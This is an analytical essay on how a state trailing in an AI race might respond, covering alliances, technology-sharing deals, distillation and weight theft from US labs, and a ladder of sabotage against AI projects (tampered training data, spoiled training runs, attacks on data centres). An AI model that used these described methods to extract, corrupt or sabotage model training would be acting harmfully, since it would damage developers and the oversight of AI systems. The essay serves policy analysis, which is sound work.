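British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, but in 1946 the US Congress barred the sharing of atomic secrets with any country. Britain responded by racing to develop its own weapons. A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952 and had a working hydrogen bomb by November 1957.

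The Americans reopened the exchange only after that, in July 1958, when the two governments signed an agreement to share nuclear weapons designs and materials. Congress had changed the law that summer to allow such sharing, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain therefore had to advance its own program considerably before it could depend on the United States. It soon began using an American warhead design in its own bombs.

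Relying on American missiles left Britain exposed to American decisions. Britain cancelled its own Blue Streak missile in 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. President Kennedy's government cancelled Skybolt in late 1962, which left Britain with no successor weapon until Kennedy agreed to sell it Polaris. Britain later bought Trident missiles, which come from a stock it shares with the US Navy in Georgia. It builds its own warheads and submarines, and the prime minister can order a launch without American permission.

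This arrangement has lasted 68 years, and in 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from the part of the agreement that covers transfers of material and equipment. Britain and the United States had the same main enemy throughout, so an American lead did not endanger Britain. France faced that enemy too, but when Kennedy offered it Polaris on similar terms, President de Gaulle refused in January 1963 because he did not want France's survival to depend on another country's decisions.

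Britain's experience is good evidence about how an ally behaves when it trails, and Japan or Britain itself might follow the same course in AI. It is much weaker evidence about China. The formal model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* similarly implies that it is generally better to bandwagon with friends and balance against enemies.

### The Soviet retreat in the 1980s

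By the early 1980s, Soviet military leaders knew they were falling behind in electronics. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that modern military power depended on computers, and that American children played with them while parts of his defence ministry had none. He doubted the Soviet Union could catch up without an economic revolution.

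Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, first tried to speed up economic growth. His five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 raised investment in machine-building and let military spending keep growing. He began to retreat in 1987, when he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and by February 1989 the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

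Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01), explain the Soviet retreat mainly by material decline. Growth had slowed while the armed forces took perhaps 15 to 20 percent of national output, more than twice the American share, and allies in Eastern Europe were a further expense. Companies in the United States, Western Europe and Japan were also developing technology together, in networks that did not include the Soviet bloc. Isolation therefore cost more every year, and retreat offered both savings and a way into these networks. Brooks and Wohlforth stress that many conservative officials and officers accepted that commitments had to shrink, though they disliked how far Gorbachev went.

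Robert English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that decline left Soviet leaders with several options. Another general secretary could have made small cuts and carried on for years. English argues that Gorbachev chose a much larger retreat because he and his advisers had absorbed ideas about shared security and closer ties with the West that reformist Soviet intellectuals had been developing for decades.

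Brooks and Wohlforth better explain why so few people in the leadership fought the early cuts, but English better explains why the cuts went so far. North Korea, a comparison neither side relies on, supports his case because it has lived with a far larger technological lag for decades without retreating. A lag makes retreat attractive to leaders who already want other things for their country, such as trade and foreign technology.

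The retreat lasted only a few years before the Soviet state collapsed in December 1991. Russia's first government then sought partnership with the West, but relations had soured by the mid-1990s. In the 2000s a richer Russia rebuilt its forces. Chinese leaders have studied the collapse closely. Xi Jinping told officials in late 2012 that the Soviet party fell partly because its beliefs had wavered and nobody was man enough to resist. A Chinese official who proposed a general retreat would have to explain why it would not end the same way.

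### Trading restraint for technology

A trailing state might leave the race more willingly if the leader compensated it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a deal between two states researching AI. In each period, a state can spend resources on research that may produce a discovery. Ordinary discoveries bring modest benefits, but one discovery will be transformative AI, which gives the state that reaches it a lasting gain and the other a lasting loss. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

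Under the deal, the trailing state stops researching. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing. The trailing state gives up its chance at transformative AI in return for a growing stock of technology it didn't have to pay for. The leader no longer risks losing, and both sides suffer fewer accidents.

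According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the deal fails if the two states are too close, because a state that is just behind has a good chance of winning and will not stop. When the stakes are high, the gap can also be too wide, since a leader with little to fear will keep its discoveries to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, losing would hurt the trailing state four times as much as winning would benefit the leader. A state one discovery behind then races, a state two behind takes the deal, and when the gap is three the leader refuses to share.

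Paying a trailing state to accept second place often works less well than sharing technology with it. The gap keeps growing while the leader pays, and eventually the trailing state falls so far behind that the leader can stop. The trailing state foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps it close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

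Proponents of this view cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, including several that could have built one within years, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. American and Soviet security guarantees also account for part of this. Some studies find, however, that civilian help made recipients more likely to seek a bomb.

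The model's weakest assumption is that the losing state keeps the benefits of the shared technology forever. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could take them away, and a trailing state that expects this has little reason to accept the deal. This is a commitment problem, meaning that the side that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise now.

So far, American policy has been closer to selling chips to China than to using them as a bargaining tool. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he asked for 25 percent of the revenue but no promise of restraint. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had argued in July that selling China less advanced chips would make its developers addicted to American technology. Beijing's limits on buying American chips suggest that it also thought this could happen.

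### Middle powers and AI

In 2025 and 2026, most countries were choosing whose AI to use rather than whether to race. The United Arab Emirates aligned itself most closely with the United States. G42, its main AI company, had already agreed to remove Chinese hardware. In May 2025, G42 announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, and in November the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42. This fits the motive Schweller describes well, because the Emirates faced no threat from American AI and stood to gain a great deal. But in September 2025, G42 also helped release a model built on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba.

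Singapore, a close American security partner, made a similar choice that November, when its national AI programme based a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen. Using an open model creates a weaker tie than renting a data centre, because the supplier cannot take back a model that others have already downloaded.

American pressure can limit how far a country turns to Chinese AI. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Huawei chips. The US Commerce Department had warned days earlier that using those chips anywhere might break American export rules, and the minister's office withdrew her remarks within a day. Chinese AI has done best where American companies do not operate. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had more than half the chatbot market in Belarus and over 40 percent in Russia.

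Joining the American side doesn't guarantee steady treatment. Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025, but by December Washington had suspended it in a trade dispute that included Britain's tax on digital companies.

Other countries are building their own models. France has Mistral, which raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025 in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to develop national models that would perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's best. In January 2026 it dropped the team from Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model used a component from Qwen. South Korea is seeking independence in models because a rival could leave hidden flaws in them or stop releasing new versions, but it still depends on the United States for hardware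 and had arranged to buy about 260,000 Nvidia chips.

These governments have made the kind of choice Horowitz describes for carriers and nuclear weapons, relying on alliances, cheap substitutes and partial adoption instead of running a full race. None of them was close to the lead, so they had much less to give up than China would.

### Great powers that joined their main rival

Great powers have occasionally sided with their chief rival, usually after losing a war to it. Schweller lists Russia, Austria and Prussia among the states that allied with Napoleon as French power grew. Tsar Alexander I made his alliance at Tilsit in July 1807, weeks after the French had beaten his army, and joined Napoleon's trade blockade of Britain. He broke with the blockade at the end of 1810 because it was damaging Russian trade, and France invaded in 1812 with the help of Austrian and Prussian troops.

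The Soviet Union had not been defeated when Stalin made his pact with Hitler in August 1939. The pact gave it eastern Poland and a free hand in the Baltic states, which fits Schweller's account of joining for gain, though he notes that Stalin may simply have wanted Britain and France to do the fighting. The pact lasted 22 months, until Germany attacked.

The peaceful examples that lasted longer involve a third state. China and the United States fought each other in Korea but drew together after 1971 because the Soviet Union had become the greater danger to Beijing. Around 1900, Britain conceded a series of disputes to the United States, including control of a future Panama canal, because it was more worried about Russia and Germany. By Walt's definition, China and Britain were both balancing. In AI, neither China nor the United States has a more dangerous rival that would push it towards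 the other.

A very large lead in AI might, without a war, put a trailing great power in the position Prussia was in under Napoleon, with no ally to turn to and no prospect of resisting. The trailing state would then obey for as long as the lead lasted. The remnants of Napoleon's army left Russia in December 1812, and by March 1813 Prussia had changed sides and declared war on him.

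## The view that it will steal what it lacks

A government that cannot afford to race, and does not trust the leader enough to side with it, can still copy the leader's work. Copying is usually cheaper and quicker than research because the leader has already paid for the failed experiments. If a laboratory tries twenty training methods in a year and two of them work, a spy needs to steal only those two.

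Stealing is also less dangerous than attacking. Governments usually respond to industrial espionage with arrests, expulsions and sanctions, and even Soviet atomic spying did not lead to war. A joint test gives the trailing state another reason to steal, because its intelligence services learn from the results which company has something worth taking.

Theft helps a state most when the leader's advantage is stored in files. A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called its weights, and a copy works as well as the original, whereas a country that steals the plans of a jet engine still has to build the engine. If the state that solved 70 of the 200 test problems obtained the weights of the model that solved 160, it could probably solve 160 too within days, and the owner might never notice the theft.

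### What a state could take

The value of stolen technology depends on what the thief lacks, and China lacks enough advanced chips. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations combined own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), Mahmood argues forcefully that China relies on theft and calls for tougher American measures.

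Stealing a model's weights would save such a state the most computing power at once. Mahmood puts the cost of the largest single training runs in 2024 at up to $400 million. The file itself is small. The Information reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and would fill the memory of about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. Serving many users at once takes far more chips, so a state with few of them could give a stolen model to its hackers or weapons designers but could not spread it through a whole economy.

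Training methods keep their value longer. A method that halves the computing power needed for training doubles the training a state can do on the chips it owns, for the next model and the one after it. Much of this knowledge is in engineers' heads, so a state can acquire some of it by hiring them, which is often legal. Beijing has reportedly made researchers at DeepSeek hand in their passports, which suggests it fears losing knowledge this way too.

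Chips relieve the shortage directly, but smugglers have to move them physically and in large numbers. The largest American smuggling case, which the Justice Department announced in March 2026, involved $2.5 billion, according to a congressman quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), an opinion piece. That is about a seventh of what Alibaba plans to spend on AI in an average year and about 3 percent of what Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025.

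A model's outputs are the easiest thing to take, since the owner sells them. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a very small open model on worked solutions from American commercial models. The untrained model solved fewer than 1 percent of school-level word problems. Training on questions and final answers raised this to about 3 percent, and training on the worked solutions raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On much harder mathematics problems, the model solved 11 percent after training on final answers alone and between 12 and 16 percent after training on worked solutions. Outputs can therefore teach a weak model a great deal, though a model this small learned little about hard problems.

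Thieves use the same general methods as in other industries. They recruit employees, break into networks, buy through front companies in third countries, and open accounts under false names.

### The Soviet copy of IBM's computers

In the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making computers of many different designs, and a program written for one would seldom run on another. In April 1964 IBM had announced the System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. Customers soon wrote thousands of programs for it.

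The Soviet government ordered its own unified family of computers in December 1967, and engineers argued for two years about the design. Sergei Lebedev, who had built the BESM-6, the fastest Soviet computer of the time, warned that a country that copied would always be behind. Bashir Rameev, another leading designer, preferred to work with the British company ICL. In December 1969 the ministry in charge chose to copy IBM. East German engineers were already copying a System/360, and Soviet planners wanted its software, which their own programmers would have needed years to replace.

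Engineers in six communist countries worked together to copy the System/360's architecture, which is the set of instructions that a program can give the machine. They designed their own circuits to carry out those instructions. The first machines appeared in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360. By then IBM was selling the System/370, and the communist version of the newer machine reached customers around 1978, again about seven years late.

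People still disagree about whether copying caused this lag. Defenders of copying can point to the thousands of compatible computers that Soviet offices and factories received, with ready-made software. But the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the decision to copy one of America's great victories in the Cold War. Rameev left the project, and several teams that had designed original machines lost their work or their funding.

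Lebedev's institute went on designing its own computers instead of copying IBM, so it offers a rough test of whether copying caused the Soviet lag. It fell behind too. Its Elbrus machine, ready around 1980, was slower than the American Cray-1 of 1976. This suggests that the main trouble lay in the factories, which made poor chips and disk drives. Copying probably gave the Soviet Union more usable computers than it would otherwise have had, but it also ended most of the work that might have led to different designs.

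### The Farewell documents

The Soviet Union also stole technology in bulk, and the West learned the extent of the theft from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He worked in Moscow for the directorate that evaluated stolen science and technology. In 1981 and early 1982 he gave the French about 4,000 documents, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the leak in July 1981. Gus Weiss, who studied the documents for the White House, later wrote that they identified more than 200 technology collectors working under cover in the West.

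The documents described a system in which Soviet weapons ministries requested specific Western products and papers from a central commission, which passed the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and the East European services. A US government report of September 1985 put the number of requests at more than 3,500 a year, about a third of which these services met. They brought in roughly 100,000 documents a year and several thousand pieces of equipment. Soviet military researchers used about half of the equipment and only a fifth of the documents.

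Washington published these figures while arguing for stricter export controls, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But the low rate of use suggests the danger was less serious, as does Marshal Ogarkov's complaint about the shortage of computers, made after more than a decade of this collecting.

### The American charges against Chinese firms

Most recent accusations by American companies and officials concern distillation. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending its Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the requests and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had identified the laboratories partly from technical data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior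 Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with these firms and supports export controls on chips, and outsiders cannot check its counts. It made a larger accusation in a June letter, alleging that Alibaba had illicitly extracted Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

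In April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, signed a memorandum about industrial-scale distillation. In July the US government accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm at the time that Moonshot had distilled K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

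The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency made the broadest claim in their joint advisory of 8 September, which said that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy (quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). They also said that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies stopped short of saying that Beijing had directed the campaigns.

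The best evidence that distillation is common comes from Chinese researchers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, having another OpenAI model translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported another Reuters review, which found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. These papers prove that distillation happens, but the projects they describe are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

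The public evidence about other kinds of theft is thinner. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors quoted him boasting that he could replicate Google's platform of ten thousand linked chips and adapt it to Chinese conditions. Mahmood's account of weight theft relies on interviews with employees of American laboratories, who said they believed that foreign states regularly steal model weights.

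China denies the distillation charges and also defends distillation. In July the commerce ministry said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. That argument is weak if MiniMax could switch to a new model in a day. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials privately told American officials the same month that they were open to acting against real intellectual property theft, but made no commitments.

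Distillation is a standard technique and is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so the dispute is mainly about permission and false accounts. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general without telling companies to distil American models. Distillation is therefore weaker evidence for the prediction than the Soviet case, in which ministries ordered what they wanted from the KGB. Chinese firms short of chips would also have a commercial reason to copy even if their government had never compared itself with Washington.

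### How much of China's progress copying explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Mahmood bases his argument for this on timing. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a fairly steady few months, which he thinks a cycle of copying and release explains better than independent research does. But a laboratory that learned from published American papers and from trying American products would also follow some months behind.

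Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a House committee in April that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) lists original Chinese work that American researchers recognise, such as new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the computing power a model needs to process long texts. He thinks Chinese laboratories stay close through some combination of efficiency, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation and other factors. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, said in July that Kimi K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

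The history of the gap supports Chan. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American laboratories, charts the two countries' best scores on a combined index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap falls from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grows to about 9 by November 2025. The three agencies say the campaigns they describe began in late 2024. Most of the catching up therefore came before most of the reported copying, and the gap widened during 2025.

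Some earlier copying may have gone unreported. A House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably distilled OpenAI's models to build the systems that nearly closed the gap. Chinese laboratories might also have fallen further behind in 2025 without distillation. SCSP cautions that the scores cannot separate the two causes. Most likely, distillation has helped Chinese firms considerably, and Washington overstates its role when it calls copying the core of their work.

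### Whether AI is harder to copy than it looks

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build a version of Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, because German shipyards and steelworks could already do most of what British ones could. A stealth fighter depends on a huge number of parts that must work together, and on skills that large teams build up over decades and seldom write down. Chinese hackers stole files about American fighters, but China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, flew with Russian engines for years.

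This objection hardly applies to using a stolen AI model. Engineers all over the world run open models without help from the people who trained them, and stolen weights would work the same way.

It applies better to building the next model. Weights do not reveal the training data or the hundreds of experiments that failed, and a team that has never trained a model of that size would have to discover much of this itself. But China already has teams that have done so, and by Chan's figures, as many as half of the researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022 were Chinese. Unlike a stolen engine part, a stolen model can also write code and suggest experiments for the people who stole it.

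Chips are more like the jet engine. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, but that commercial use is probably years away. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, because the copier still has to train a model on what it collects. So a state short of chips can get a good model by theft more easily than it can get the means of making better ones.

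### What theft cannot do

A state that steals from the leader gets only what the leader had on the day of the theft. Even if China obtained every file from an American laboratory tonight, the laboratory would still have its chips and staff and be working on the next model. Distillation has a similar limit, because answers from a stronger model mostly teach a weaker one what the stronger one can already do. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. Lebedev said something similar about IBM.

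Some countries have overtaken the rivals they copied. Francis Cabot Lowell toured British textile mills around 1811 and memorised how their power looms worked, and by the end of the century American industry as a whole had passed Britain's. But he and his partners also improved the loom, put spinning and weaving under one roof, and sold to a fast-growing market. In AI, a state could overtake its rival this way only if it had enough chips to improve on what it took.

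Once theft is discovered, the leader also becomes harder to steal from. After the Farewell documents, France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and Western governments tightened controls on computer exports. The CIA also began passing faulty goods to the Soviet collectors. According to Weiss, these included flawed turbines for a gas pipeline and computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment.

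The American response to distillation has begun to resemble this. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would publish a list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The September advisory recommended that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A Chinese laboratory could then no longer be sure that its training data was sound, although The Next Web notes that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Kratsios predicts that capabilities built on copying will not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

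Writers at Lawfare doubted in the spring that the American plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and OpenAI's complaint about Moonshot five months later suggests they were right, at least about that firm. Beijing has treated the accusations as an attack on its industry. The day after the advisory, the commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

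## The view that it will threaten or attack the leader's projects

A trailing state can narrow the gap by slowing the leader down as well as by speeding itself up. Delaying the leader's next model by six months narrows the gap as much as finishing its own model six months early. Delay may also be easier for a state that is short of chips, since cutting a power line takes none and corrupting a training run takes few. But sabotage is dangerous because the leader may treat it as an act of war.

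### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version of this view is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Its inventors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that rivals will sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" before it succeeds.

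"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, would endanger everyone except its owner. If the owner loses control of the system, every country's survival may be at risk. If the owner keeps control, it may gain the kind of superiority that the Spanish conquistadors had over the Aztecs. A rival government loses either way, so the paper argues that it will act rather than wait, and that governments that understand this should hold back from an outright bid. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike.

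Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures. A state starts with espionage, because saboteurs have to know which project to hit. Then it tries covert sabotage. A bribed or blackmailed employee might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that is not enough, the state can launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it. The next step is to use bombs and missiles, which the three think will probably be unnecessary. The last is to threaten things unrelated to AI.

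They predict that great powers will behave this way by default, and they recommend that governments make the arrangement more stable, because a slower and more equal race would leave more time to make AI safe. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

### Why a promise from the leader may not be enough

The leading state could try to prevent an attack by promising not to abuse its lead. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why a rival may not believe such a promise even when the leader means it.

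Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, such as influence over a region. If they went to war now, each would have an even chance of winning all of it. After the leader makes a breakthrough in AI, its chance would rise to 80 percent and the trailing state's would fall to 20 percent. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins.

If the trailing state fights now, it can expect 40, which is half of the 100 at stake minus the 10 it would lose by fighting. If it waits, the leader will be able to expect 70 from a war (80 minus 10), so it will reject any peaceful division that gives it less. The trailing state will then get 30 at most. It therefore does better to fight now, although a lasting 50-50 split would be better for both sides than war.

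The leader would gladly promise that split today. But once it has the breakthrough, it can get 70 by breaking its word, and no court or stronger state can stop it. The same commitment problem threatens deals to share technology.

The leader could also try making concessions in advance. Suppose the two states divide a new 100 every year, the breakthrough is a year away, and a war now would settle the shares for good, leaving the trailing state with 40 a year after losses. The leader could hand over the whole 100 this year and 30 in each later year. Over five years the trailing state would collect 220, more than the 200 it could expect from war. Over ten years it would collect 370, less than the 400 it could expect from war. The totals are equal at seven years. Concessions in advance therefore work only if the trailing state does not expect to stay weak for long.

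The trailing state will wait if war is costly enough. If war costs each side 60, fighting now is worth minus 10, while waiting leaves the state with zero at worst. With these odds, it will certainly fight if the two sides' costs add up to less than 30, which is how far the odds are about to move against it. It will not fight if its own cost is above 50. Between these limits, the choice depends on how much it expects the leader to leave it.

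An open war between the United States and China could become nuclear, and the losses would then be far above 50 on this scale. The commitment problem alone does not give Beijing a reason to bomb American data centres unless its leaders think they could keep the fight small, or regard defeat as no better than nuclear war. It does give them a reason to consider deniable sabotage, which might delay the breakthrough with much smaller losses.

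### Whether China would do it

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the chance of each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot compete in AI.

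He puts the chance at about 70 percent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. The best objection is that China has nuclear weapons. To make China helpless, the United States would have to disable almost all of them at once, and China can keep their control systems off any network that hackers could reach. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads might survive even if a swarm of tiny drones blocked the missile launchers. Fearon also doubts that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state can counter each new method of attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report Fearon's view but point out that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a state quick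 to shoot in a crisis.

Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects to lose its power, will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. His list of possible attacks goes further than the original ladder and includes hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the country. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

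Fear of retaliation is the strongest reason to doubt that China would go far up this list. Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with one another, and a strike on American soil would probably bring a fierce response. There is also no obvious moment to act. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. An AI company can add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, and no single step may look worth a war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM*. It finds that the proposal, as it stands, does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line.

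Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably fly its jets more aggressively if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could also show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. This seems a fair answer on red lines, but it does not reduce the danger of retaliation.

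Finally, Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down under attack rather than risk a world war. The United States might instead continue AI development in hardened underground data centres, or spread each training run over many sites. Officials might also assume that Beijing was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. Delaney counters that moving AI development underground would take years and a lot of money, and the delay would give China time to catch up.

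Multiplying the three figures gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole thesis holds, including an American retreat. But Delaney's definition of a Chinese attack already requires a six-month delay, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay (70 percent times 60 percent). Both results depend on one analyst's judgement about events that have no close precedent, though the estimates are still useful for locating disagreements. Someone who trusts nuclear deterrence will lower the 70 percent, and someone who thinks Americans would never give in to sabotage will lower the last 60 percent.

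### What raises the odds of an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, use three scenarios to assess whether a race to AGI could lead to war. They conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

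RAND, an American research organisation, published a later version of the study. Clark (2025) quotes its four variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders: the kind of shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. A state may see conflict as inevitable, even without a war, if it expects the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

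The variables correspond roughly to the numbers in the bargaining example. The shift is the fall in the trailing state's chances from 50 percent to 20, and the cost is the 10 or the 60. Expecting excessive demands means expecting the leader to keep all it can. The example left out how well an attack would work, because in it a war now would settle matters. If the attack only delayed the breakthrough by a year, the trailing state would suffer the full losses of war and then face the same problem again.

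According to Clark's quotation, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. Slow adoption of AI makes an attack less likely, because a state that is behind can hope to catch up. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report a similar pattern from RAND exercises in which players advised a simulated US national security adviser during an AI crisis. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The exercises are weak evidence about trailing states, since the players were advising the United States and had nothing to lose.

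If a state with a monopoly on AGI is more dangerous than one that fears a rival's monopoly, the most likely reason is that it has better tools. It could use AGI to find targets, break into networks and defend itself against retaliation, which would make an attack easier and less risky. If so, a trailing state that learns it is far behind has as much reason to prepare to be attacked as to plan an attack. Rendall and colleagues mention that a weaker state that is losing ground may be tempted to prepare in a dangerous way, by letting AI systems make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet Union similarly built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", to make sure it could retaliate.

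### Sabotage as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, played once, in which the alternative to cooperating is sabotage rather than racing. Both economies would grow fastest if the two states cooperated, but in the game each sabotages the other.

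Root then makes the game more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough, letting the states play repeatedly, and allowing them to strike first. Each addition makes competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, because in many games players cooperate more when they expect to meet again and can punish cheating. A race that one side may win for good probably weakens this incentive, since the loser might not get another turn. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to other actors, and systems that do not follow human intentions.

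The outcome of a prisoner's dilemma follows from its payoffs. Root's first game therefore explains how two states could both choose sabotage when neither wants the result, but it gives no independent evidence that Washington and Beijing see the payoffs this way. The game also treats the two states alike, whereas in practice the state with fewer chips loses more when its rival retaliates in kind, because it has less to spare.

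### What past attackers did

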